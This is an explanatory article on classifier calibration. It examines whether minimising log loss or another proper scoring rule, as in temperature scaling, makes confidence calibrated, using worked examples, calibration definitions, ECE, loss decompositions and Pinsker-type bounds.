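# Does recalibrating with a proper scoring rule make a classifier's confidence calibrated?

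## What are proper scoring rules, recalibration and confidence calibration?

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and most modern classifiers also assign a probability to each class. The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's *confidence*. For example, a network that assigns 0.95 to "cat" predicts a cat with confidence 0.95. People usually call a classifier calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of its answers with 80% confidence are right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported that the neural networks of the time were mostly not calibrated in this sense, with confidence often well above accuracy. They proposed a correction that adjusts a single number, which has since become the most popular one.

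Suppose a network's confidence averages 95% on new images, but its accuracy is 80%. An engineer collects a few thousand labelled images that the network never trained on and divides the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen to minimise log loss on those images. The engineer then ships the result as "calibrated". *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives the usual justification: log loss is a proper scoring rule, so minimising it should lead to well-calibrated predictions.

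The engineer could now mean several things by "calibrated". The weakest is that average confidence has come down to 80%. A stronger claim is that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and a still stronger one is that the probability on every class, including unlikely ones, matches a frequency. Whether a low log loss supports any of these claims depends on what "proper" means and on what the engineer minimised the loss over.

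### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast based on the outcome. *Log loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, measured in nats. Machine-learning papers also call it cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. The penalty is 0.105 nats if the forecast gave the true class a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 nats if it gave 0.1. The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no event is $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast probability of "yes" and $y$ is 1 if the outcome is "yes" and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences over all classes, which some papers divide by the number of classes.

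Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the key property. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the expected penalty of the forecast $P$ when outcomes really follow the distribution $Q$. The rule is *proper* if

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and *strictly proper* if equality holds only at $P=Q$. In other words, no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities, and under a strictly proper rule nothing else does as well.

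Suppose that rain really has probability 0.7. A forecast $q$ then has expected log loss $-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$. The slope of this curve is $-0.7/q+0.3/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q=0.7$. The expected Brier score works out to $(q-0.7)^2+0.21$, so its lowest point is also 0.7. Absolute error, $|q-y|$, looks just as reasonable as a penalty and is not proper:

| Forecast | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
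|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| **0.7** | **0.611** | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | **0.30** |

A forecaster who is scored by absolute error and thinks rain is more likely than not does best by announcing a 100% chance of rain. Brier designed his score in 1950 to prevent this kind of gaming, as Waghmare and Ziegel recount, and McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

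Both proper scores rank the same forecast best, but they rank the others differently. The Brier score ranks 0.5 and 0.9 equal, while log loss ranks 0.5 clearly higher. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many outcomes. This matters in practice because every classifier people recalibrate is an imperfect forecaster.

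The same result holds when forecasts depend on an input. Among all functions from inputs to probability vectors, a strictly proper score has its lowest expected value only at the true conditional probabilities of the classes given the input. A predictor that reached that minimum would be calibrated in every sense below. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) state this guarantee for the minimum with unlimited data, and add that overfitting or an unsuitable model can still leave a network poorly calibrated. The engineer adjusts only one positive number, so the search covers a small fraction of these functions.

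### Recalibration and temperature scaling

*Recalibration* changes a trained model's probabilities by a function fitted on held-out labelled data, and leaves the model itself alone. The most common version works on the *logits*, the raw class scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ that a network computes last. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. *Temperature scaling* divides every logit by the same $T>0$ first:

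$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T}+\dots+e^{z_K/T}}.$$

At $T=1$ the original probabilities come back. For an image with logits 4, 2 and 0 the effect is as follows.

| Temperature | Cat (logit 4) | Dog (logit 2) | Horse (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 spreads them further apart. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the network predicts "cat" at any temperature and its accuracy over a test set stays the same. The engineer can therefore change the 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy only by changing the confidence.

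The fitted temperature minimizes average log loss over the whole held-out set, and the same $T$ then applies to every input. If the image does show a cat, going from $T=1$ to $T=2$ raises the loss from 0.143 to 0.408 nats. If it shows a dog, the loss falls from 2.143 to 1.408. If all images like this one show either cats or dogs, $T=2$ gives a lower average loss on them when more than about 26% are dogs. Fitting $T$ balances such increases and decreases across the held-out set.

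Temperature scaling does not require access to the logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$. They trace the idea to Cox, who in 1958 used this one-parameter family to test whether two-class forecasts needed any correction.

Recalibrating with log loss can help even though the network was usually already trained on log loss. Guo and colleagues observed that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Its log loss on new data can then get worse even while its accuracy improves. Recalibration fits a single parameter on fresh data, so it is much less likely to overfit in this way. Mattei and Loureiro accept overfitting as the classical explanation but warn that theory on very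 large models suggests a more complicated source of overconfidence.

### Four meanings of "calibrated"

A classifier gives a random input $X$ a probability vector $f(X)$, whose entry for class $k$ is $f_k(X)$. The predicted class is $\hat y(X)$, the confidence is $c(X)$, and the true class is $Y$.

- **Canonical calibration.** Among inputs with the probability vector $p$, the classes occur with frequencies $p$: $P(Y=k \mid f(X)=p)=p_k$ for every class $k$ and vector $p$.
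- **Class-wise calibration.** For each class separately, among inputs with probability $q$ for that class, a fraction $q$ belong to it: $P(Y=k \mid f_k(X)=q)=q$ for every $k$ and $q$.
- **Confidence calibration.** Among predictions with confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ are correct: $P(Y=\hat y(X) \mid c(X)=c)=c$ for every $c$.
- **Mean calibration.** Average confidence equals overall accuracy: $E[c(X)]=P(Y=\hat y(X))$.

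Canonical calibration implies confidence, class-wise and mean calibration. If every vector whose largest entry is 0.8 matches the class frequencies, then the predicted class is right 80% of the time for each of these vectors. It is therefore right 80% of the time for all of them together, which is confidence calibration. The same argument gives class-wise calibration if we fix the entry for one class instead of the largest entry. Averaging confidence calibration over all confidence levels gives mean calibration.

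None of these steps holds in reverse. A counterexample for the last one is a classifier that gives half its answers with confidence 0.9 and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with confidence 0.7 and gets 90% right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 80%, but it is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

Confidence calibration does not give class-wise calibration either. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, have a neat example about patients and diseases. With just two diseases, A and B, it looks like this:

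| Share of patients | Forecast (A, B) | Actual frequencies (A, B) | Predicted disease | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 50% | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.0, 1.0) | B | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Every prediction has confidence 0.6, and 60% of predictions are right, so confidence calibration holds exactly. But a patient who hears "disease A, 60%" has a 20% chance of having disease A.

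With two classes, canonical and class-wise calibration are equivalent, because the second probability is one minus the first. Confidence calibration is equivalent to them only if "confidence" means the probability of one fixed class, such as "spam". If it means the larger of the two probabilities, the patients in the example are a counterexample. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) and *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) both state that all three are equivalent with two classes, which is incorrect under this second definition.

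What about the other direction? Silva Filho and colleagues rank class-wise calibration as the stronger notion but concede in a footnote that in rare cases a classifier can have it without confidence calibration. Three equally common forecasts are enough to build such a case:

| Forecast | Actual frequencies | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
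| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first class has probability 0.4 in two of the rows and occurs there with frequencies 0.5 and 0.3, which average to 0.4. The other entries balance in the same way, so the predictions are class-wise calibrated. They are not confidence calibrated, because predictions with confidence 0.4 are right half the time, and they are not mean calibrated, because overall accuracy (53%) is above average confidence (50%). Canonical calibration implies both class-wise and confidence calibration, but neither of these implies the other, and of the two only confidence calibration implies mean calibration.

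A classifier can have both confidence calibration and class-wise calibration without having canonical calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed an example whose six forecasts are the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated in the first two senses, but when it forecasts (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the actual class frequencies are 0.0, 0.7 and 0.3. They use driving to show why the difference matters. A forecast of 90% "no creature" and 10% "person" has the same confidence as one of 90% "no creature" and 10% "animal", but a car might need to react quite differently to each.

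Most work settles for confidence calibration largely for practical reasons. Checking canonical calibration directly requires many inputs with nearly the same probability vector, and Gupta and Ramdas consider this infeasible once there are about four or five classes. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) also cites the amount of data needed as the motive for the weaker notions.

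Papers use the term "top-label calibration" in two senses. Minderer and colleagues write "top-label or argmax calibration" for plain confidence calibration, which groups predictions by confidence alone. Gupta and Ramdas use "top-label" for a stricter condition, $P(Y=\hat y(X) \mid \hat y(X), c(X))=c(X)$, which groups predictions by both confidence and predicted class. The predictions for the patients above meet the first condition but miss the second by 0.4 in both rows. Real networks show a milder form of this. Gupta and Ramdas took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and looked at its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy in that group was close to the average confidence of 0.545, but it was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another.

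### Expected calibration error

The distance from confidence calibration has a natural measure, the *true confidence-calibration error*:

$$E\,\bigl|\,P(Y=\hat y(X)\mid c(X))-c(X)\,\bigr|.$$

Nobody can compute this from a finite test set without some approximation, because a network rarely gives exactly the same confidence twice. The usual way out is to group predictions of similar confidence into bins. Meteorologists did this long ago; Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, averages the gaps over $M$ bins:

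$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of test predictions, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ the accuracy and average confidence inside the bin. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Minderer and colleagues 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions.

Suppose that the engineer's recalibrated network produces these results on 1,000 test images:

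| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Above 0.85 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.04. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, and mean calibration holds exactly because the network's underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels its overconfidence in the highest. With a single bin for all 1,000 images, the ECE would be zero, which is one sign of how much the estimate depends on the binning.

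A low ECE is also weak evidence that the probabilities are good, because ECE is not a proper score. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a classifier can ignore its input, always return the overall class frequencies, and be perfectly calibrated. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives an example in which 60% of examples belong to class 1, so a constant forecast of 60% has perfect ECE but poor accuracy.

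Unlike that constant forecast, an informed classifier might distinguish two equally common kinds of input, one where class 1 has probability 0.9 and one where it has probability 0.3, and forecast exactly those values. Both classifiers have a true confidence-calibration error of zero, but the informed one is right 80% of the time and the constant one 60%. The informed classifier also has a lower log loss (0.468 against 0.673 nats) and a lower Brier score (0.15 against 0.24), because a proper score penalizes missing information as well as calibration loss, the part that the best possible recalibration would remove.

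Reporting accuracy alongside confidence calibration still doesn't show whether the confidences are useful. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes a transformation that keeps every predicted class and sets the confidence on every input to the overall accuracy. Instead of fitting a temperature, the engineer could assign 80% confidence to all of the network's answers. Accuracy would stay at 80% and confidence calibration would hold, but the confidences wouldn't help decide which images a person should check.

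## What does a near-optimal score guarantee about calibration?

Fitting a temperature gave the engineer's network a lower log loss. Three different claims could take us from there to "calibrated":

- The predictor with the lowest possible expected log loss is calibrated. This is true, because that predictor gives the true probabilities.
- A predictor whose log loss is close to the lowest possible has a small calibration error. This is also true, but the loss has to be very close before the guarantee is worth much.
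- The best predictor in a restricted family, such as one network at all possible temperatures, is calibrated. This is false in general.

People often run these together. Strict properness by itself proves only the claim about the lowest possible loss, which no real classifier reaches.

### What recalibration can and cannot remove

Take all the inputs to which a classifier gives the same probability vector $f(X)$, and let $C$ be the vector of actual class frequencies among them, so $C_k=P(Y=k\mid f(X))$. Canonical calibration means that $C=f(X)$ for every vector. Class $k$ occurs with frequency $C_k$ in this group and costs $-\ln f_k(X)$ each time, so the average log loss in the group is $-\sum_k C_k\ln f_k(X)$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k C_k\ln C_k$ gives

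$$-\sum_k C_k\ln f_k(X)=\underbrace{\sum_k C_k\ln\frac{C_k}{f_k(X)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(C\|f)}+\underbrace{\Bigl(-\sum_k C_k\ln C_k\Bigr)}_{H(C)}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(C\|f)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two vectors are equal. $H(C)$ is the entropy of $C$, which is what a forecaster would pay for announcing the actual frequencies. Averaging over all inputs splits the expected log loss in two:

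$$E[\text{log loss}]=E\,\mathrm{KL}(C\|f)+E\,H(C).$$

The first term is the calibration loss, written $\varepsilon$. Suppose a spam filter gives each message in a group a 95% probability of being spam, and 80% of them are spam. Its log loss on them is 0.640 nats. Predicting 80% would have given a log loss of 0.500 nats, so the calibration loss is 0.140 nats.

Meteorologists had long used this split for the Brier score, and DeGroot and Fienberg derived it in 1982 for any proper score with two outcomes. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended it to any strictly proper score and any finite number of classes. Each score has its own divergence in place of KL; for the Brier score, it is the squared distance between $C$ and $f$. Bröcker also splits the remainder into the entropy of the overall class frequencies minus a "resolution" term, which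 measures how much $C$ varies across forecasts. A forecaster can therefore improve its score by becoming better calibrated or better at distinguishing inputs.

Recalibration can reduce only the calibration loss. A recalibration function takes only $f(X)$ as input, so it must give the same output for all inputs with the same vector. The best it can do is replace $f(X)$ with $C$, which brings the calibration loss to zero and leaves $E\,H(C)$ unchanged.

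Temperature scaling is an especially simple case because anyone who knows $T$ can recover the original probabilities. Two inputs share a probability vector after the scaling only if they shared one before, so the scaling doesn't change $C$ or $E\,H(C)$. If the fitted temperature lowers the expected log loss by 0.14 nats, it has removed exactly 0.14 nats of calibration loss, but the engineer doesn't know how much is left.

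Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, split the remainder in a different way, according to what the classifier could have known from its input:

$$E[\text{log loss}]=E\,\mathrm{KL}(C\|f)+I(Y;X\mid f)+H(Y\mid X).$$

Here $I(Y;X\mid f)$ is the information about the class that is in the input but not in the forecast, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the noise that would remain even if the forecaster knew the true probabilities for every input. Recalibration reduces neither term. A better model can reduce the first, but reducing the second requires more informative inputs.

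They checked this on simulated two-class data where they knew the true probabilities. They recalibrated three forecasts: one from a logistic model that used a single input, one from a logistic model that used both inputs, and one rounded to a few levels. Recalibration removed nearly all the calibration loss in each case and left the information loss essentially unchanged. The model with both inputs had much less information loss to begin with, and the rounded forecast had more.

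These statements are about expected loss, and a recalibration function fitted to a limited sample can still increase the loss on new data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado fitted flexible increasing curves to held-out data from a data set of German credit applicants. Test log loss fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for a logistic regression but rose from 0.52 to 0.63 for a random forest. These curves are far more flexible than a single temperature, so the result mostly shows a risk of using flexible methods on small samples.

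### From calibration loss to calibration error

The calibration loss is in nats and concerns the whole probability vector, whereas the engineer wants to know how far the confidence is from the accuracy. Pinsker's inequality connects the two. In the form that Beretta, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies*, give it, it is

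$$\mathrm{KL}(C\|f)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Bigl(\sum_k|C_k-f_k|\Bigr)^2.$$

The gap for the predicted class is $g=|C_{\hat y}-f_{\hat y}|$. Both vectors sum to one, so the gaps for the other classes must add up to at least $g$. The sum on the right is therefore at least $2g$, which gives $\mathrm{KL}(C\|f)\ge 2g^2$, or $g\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(C\|f)/2}$.

The rest is averaging. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the average of $g$ over all inputs is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. The true confidence-calibration error groups inputs by confidence alone rather than by the whole vector. Merging groups can only cancel gaps of opposite sign, so it can't increase the average. Hence

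$$\text{true confidence-calibration error}\ \le\ \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

| Calibration loss $\varepsilon$ (nats) | Largest possible confidence-calibration error |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% |
| 0.005 | 5% |
| 0.0002 | 1% |

Because of the square root, a guarantee that is ten times tighter needs a calibration loss a hundred times smaller. Even if the log loss is within 0.02 nats of the best that recalibration could achieve, confidences can still be off by 10 percentage points on average.

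An unsure classifier can have nearly as much calibration error as the bound allows. If a two-class model always has confidence 0.51 and is right 56% of the time, whichever class it predicts, its calibration loss is 0.0050 nats and its calibration error is 5%, which matches the table. The bound is looser for confident models. With the same calibration loss, a model that always has 95% confidence could be overconfident by only about 2.3 points, because log loss penalizes errors more heavily when probabilities are near 0 or 1.

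The bound also covers only the average error. A calibration loss of 0.0002 nats could come entirely from 1% of the inputs, each losing 0.02 nats, and the confidence on those inputs could be wrong by 10 percentage points. The table's 1% bound therefore doesn't rule out large errors on the inputs that matter most, such as scans with a rare disease.

A small calibration error does not put a similar bound on the log loss. A classifier that always has 100% confidence and is right 99.9% of the time has a calibration error of 0.1% but an infinite log loss.

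### Why the bound is hard to use

Applying the bound requires an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, which depends on the unknown frequencies $C$. We can use the excess loss over the true probabilities instead. By the three-part split, this excess equals $\varepsilon$ plus the information loss, so it is at least $\varepsilon$ and the bound still holds. The bound then also limits the distance from the true probability of each input, which is more than calibration requires. *RankSEG* (2022), a paper on marking out objects in images, uses Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities this way to bound the average error of the probabilities for individual pixels in terms of excess log loss.

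But the excess is rarely known either. Computing it requires the noise in the labels, $H(Y\mid X)$, which is hard to estimate outside simulations because there is usually only one label per input. The engineer can measure the log loss, which is an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ because entropy is never negative. This limit is too loose to be useful, because a log loss of 0.6 nats only guarantees a calibration error below 55%.

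Recalibrating gives only a lower limit on the calibration loss, and the bound needs an upper one. If a recalibration function lowers the expected loss by 0.01 nats, the calibration loss was at least 0.01 nats before. If a second recalibration method doesn't lower the loss further, there may be no calibration loss left, or the method may be unable to represent the right correction.

### Strictly proper scores can be nearly flat

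The square-root bound comes from the shape of log loss. Strict properness alone doesn't imply the bound, because it doesn't determine how fast the expected score must rise as the forecast moves away from the true probabilities.

For a yes-or-no event, any smooth, strictly convex curve $G$ yields a strictly proper score, with penalty $-G(q)-G'(q)(y-q)$ for the forecast $q$. If the event has probability $p$, the excess of $q$ over the best forecast is

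$$G(p)-G(q)-G'(q)(p-q),$$

which is the height of the curve at $p$ above its tangent at $q$. The choice $G(q)=q^2$ gives the Brier score (up to a term that doesn't depend on the forecast) and an excess of $(p-q)^2$. Now take $G(q)=(q-0.7)^4$ instead. This curve is strictly convex too, but it is almost flat around 0.7, and the excess of the forecast 0.7 is $(p-0.7)^4$:

| Actual frequency when the forecast is 0.7 | Calibration error | Brier excess | Excess under the flat score |
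|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.75 | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.00000625 |

Multiplying the flat score by a large constant doesn't help. Halving the error divides the Brier excess by 4 and the flat excess by 16, so for small errors the flat excess becomes negligible compared with the Brier excess, whatever the constant. An exponent of 6 or 8 makes the score even flatter, so no single rate can hold for all strictly proper scores.

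Log loss avoids this because its curve, $q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q)$, has a second derivative of $1/(q(1-q))$, which is never below 4. The excess is therefore at least $2(p-q)^2$, which is Pinsker's inequality for two classes. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) shows more generally, for many classes, that how strongly the curve bends, measured by its "modulus of convexity", determines how fast the probabilities must approach the truth as the excess shrinks. Every strictly proper loss that the theorem covers has such a rate, but it can be very slow. The paper also shows that no loss can guarantee a faster rate than the square root of the excess, which log loss and the Brier score already achieve.

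Beretta and colleagues work out the details for a family of strictly proper scores called Tsallis losses. A parameter $\alpha$ selects the score: $\alpha=1$ is log loss and $\alpha=2$ is half the Brier score, up to constants. The constant in Pinsker's inequality depends on the number of classes for the Brier score but not for log loss. With 1,000 classes, guaranteeing a total error $\sum_k|C_k-f_k|$ of at most 0.1 requires an excess of at most 0.005 nats in log loss, or at most 0.00001 in the Brier score. The confidence-calibration error is at most the square root of the Brier calibration loss for any number of classes, because the squared gap for the predicted class is one of the terms in the Brier excess.

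Beretta and colleagues prove that no Pinsker-type bound exists when $\alpha$ is above 2 and there are three or more classes. With $\alpha=4$, suppose the actual frequencies are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the forecast is (0.9, 0, 0.1). The forecast swaps the two rarer classes, yet its excess is only 0.00003. Its confidence of 0.9 is still right, but these scores give little weight to errors in the small probabilities, which matter for canonical calibration, as in the earlier driving example.

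### A better score with worse calibration

Log loss adds calibration loss to other losses, so a forecaster with worse calibration can get a better score. Consider two equally common groups of patients, one in which 90% have a disease and one in which 10% do. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use this population for another example of a calibrated but uninformative forecast, a constant 0.5. Now suppose there are two less extreme forecasters. One knows the groups but is slightly overconfident, and forecasts 0.93 and 0.07. The other forecasts the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, except for a random 5% of patients, for whom it forecasts 0.5.

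| Forecaster | Calibration loss | Information loss | Noise | Total log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0% |
| 0.93 and 0.07 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.331 | 3% |
| True values, but 0.5 for a random 5% | 0 | 0.018 | 0.325 | 0.343 | 0% |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0% |

The forecaster that sometimes outputs 0.5 has no calibration error, because the 5% of patients who receive that forecast come equally from both groups and half of them have the disease. The overconfident forecaster is off by 3 points for every patient, yet it has the better log loss and the better Brier score (0.091 against 0.098). Its excess log loss of 0.006 nats gives a Pinsker bound of 5.5 points, nearly twice the actual error.

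Preferring the overconfident forecaster is reasonable, because recalibration could recover the true probabilities by turning 0.93 into 0.9 and 0.07 into 0.1, whereas nothing can recover a patient's group from a forecast of 0.5. But the overconfident forecaster is the worse calibrated of the two, even though its log loss is lower.

More overconfidence reverses the ranking. If the informed forecaster says 0.99 and 0.01 instead, its log loss is 0.470, which is worse than 0.343. Bröcker warned that when forecasts are not calibrated, the score may not favour the better-informed one, because its poor calibration can outweigh its extra information. If both forecasts are calibrated and one can be produced from the other by discarding information, the better-informed forecast never scores worse.

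Averaging models can cause the same conflict. In another example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, two forecasters each predict a probability of 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common. The event never happens when both predict 0.25, always happens when both predict 0.75, and happens half the time when they disagree. Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with a log loss of 0.562. Their average has a lower log loss, 0.490, so someone choosing by log loss would pick it over either forecaster. But the average has a calibration error of 12.5%, because it is 0.25 when the event never happens and 0.75 when it always does.

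### The best member of a restricted family

Even the exact minimum of expected log loss over a family can be badly calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show this with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. With a single input $x$ it gives class 1 the probability

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bx)}},$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise log loss.

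In their example the two classes are equally common. Class 0 inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and class 1 inputs evenly between −1 and 3. Every input below −1 is therefore class 0, every input above 1 is class 1, and in between the two classes are equally likely. The true probability of class 1 jumps from 0 to 0.5 at −1 and from 0.5 to 1 at 1, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. By symmetry the best $a$ is zero, and with unlimited data the best $b$ is about 1.45.

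| Input | Share of inputs | Forecast for class 1 | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 25% | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 0.81 to 0.99 | 1 |

Predictions with 80% confidence are right half the time, and predictions with 85% confidence are always right. The actual confidence-calibration error is about 12%. Log loss is 0.424 nats, compared with 0.347 for the true probabilities. Every input has its own forecast, so no information is lost and the whole difference of 0.078 nats is calibration loss. For a difference of that size, Pinsker's inequality allows an error of up to 20%.

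The data are unlimited, so overfitting can't explain this, and neither can a failure of the optimiser. Setting $a$ and $b$ to zero gives a perfectly calibrated member of the family, a constant forecast of 0.5, but its log loss is 0.693. The fitted curve has a lower log loss because separating the classes reduces the loss by much more than miscalibration adds.

Temperature scaling doesn't help here either. The logit is $1.45x$, and dividing it by $T$ only changes the slope, which is already optimal. Even with unlimited held-out data, minimising a strictly proper score exactly over $T$ would give $T=1$ and leave the calibration error at 12%. A step function would remove the error entirely by mapping forecasts below 0.19 to 0, those between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5, and the rest to 1.

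Older editions of *Probability calibration*, a guide in the manual for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, stated that logistic regression "returns well calibrated predictions by default as it directly optimizes Log loss". Błasiok and colleagues quoted this sentence as an example of a folk belief that is false in general. The current edition says only that logistic regression is "more likely" to be well calibrated. It adds that the data in its example follow the kind of pattern that logistic regression assumes, and that the developers tuned the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients). It also says that a model can have a lower Brier score despite worse calibration if it separates the classes much better.

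The guide now attributes this to the "balance property" of logistic regression without such a penalty, which means that the average forecast for class 1 equals the share of class 1 on the training data. This property is much weaker than calibration. The overlapping distributions satisfy it, since the average forecast and the share of class 1 are both 0.5, but they lack even mean calibration of confidence, because average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 75%.

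The scikit-learn page *Comparison of Calibration of Classifiers* says that a proper score as the training objective is "not sufficient to guarantee a well-calibrated model by itself". Too much regularisation, or a model that doesn't fit the true pattern, can cause poor calibration even with a very large training set, according to the page, and overfitting can also cause it when there is little data. In the page's example, four kinds of classifier are trained on 100 examples and tested on 99,900. Logistic regression comes closest to calibration, with probabilities slightly too close to 0.5, but on some random versions of the data all four are poorly calibrated.

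Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, collect many reports of miscalibration after optimising a proper score and treat them as a discrepancy between theory and experiment. The reports don't conflict with the theory, which concerns the lowest loss over all possible predictors. They also argue that proper scores are unsuitable objectives for recalibration because they overfit and leave an error of unknown size. The complaint about unknown size is fair, but for temperature scaling a lower expected log loss always means a lower calibration loss, since the rest of the loss is fixed. In the overlapping example, the weakness is that the family of corrections is too narrow to produce the staircase, whichever objective is used.

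For two classes, Błasiok and colleagues show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its forecasts lowers its expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule. If the predictor is calibrated, each forecast is already the best one for the inputs that receive it. If it isn't, replacing each forecast with the actual frequency of the positive class among those inputs lowers the score. A predictor can meet this condition and still be far from the true probabilities, as a constant forecast of 0.5 can when the classes are equally common. Because it is too much to expect a neural network to meet the condition for functions with arbitrary jumps, they also study the *post-processing gap*, the improvement available from functions that can only change at a limited rate.

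## When does minimising a score within a restricted family give calibration?

Under the exact theorem of Błasiok and colleagues, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if no function of its forecasts lowers the loss, even if that loss is far from the lowest possible. In some families of models, the model with the lowest expected loss always meets this condition. A decision tree sorts inputs into leaves and gives each leaf a probability. Applying a function to the tree's output changes only these probabilities, so the result is another tree of the same size. Recalibration therefore cannot lower the expected loss of the best tree of a given size, however crude its splits are. Logistic regression lacks this guarantee, because applying a step function to its output produces a model that is no longer a logistic regression.

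Neural networks lie somewhere in between. A few extra layers can produce gradual corrections, which are the only ones that the post-processing gap counts.

### The post-processing gap and smooth calibration error

Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A permitted correction changes the forecast $f$ to $f+\eta(f)$, where $\eta$ is *1-Lipschitz*: between any two forecasts, it changes by no more than the forecasts differ. The corrected forecast must stay between 0 and 1. For squared loss, the *post-processing gap* is the most that such a correction can gain:

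$$\mathrm{gap}=E(y-f)^2-\inf_{\eta}E\bigl(y-f-\eta(f)\bigr)^2.$$

The *smooth calibration error*, or smCE, uses the same kind of function as a weight:

$$\mathrm{smCE}=\sup_{\eta}E\bigl[(y-f)\,\eta(f)\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ is 1-Lipschitz with values between −1 and 1. If $f$ is calibrated, the errors $y-f$ average to zero at every forecast and no weighting can produce anything else. With arbitrary weights, one could choose +1 wherever forecasts are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, and the result would be the average absolute calibration error. Gradual weights can't pick out errors this finely, so smCE is never larger than that average.

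The theorem connects the two quantities:

$$\mathrm{smCE}^2\le\mathrm{gap}\le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}.$$

Both halves come from expanding the square. A correction $\eta$ lowers the squared loss by

$$2E[(y-f)\eta(f)]-E[\eta(f)^2].$$

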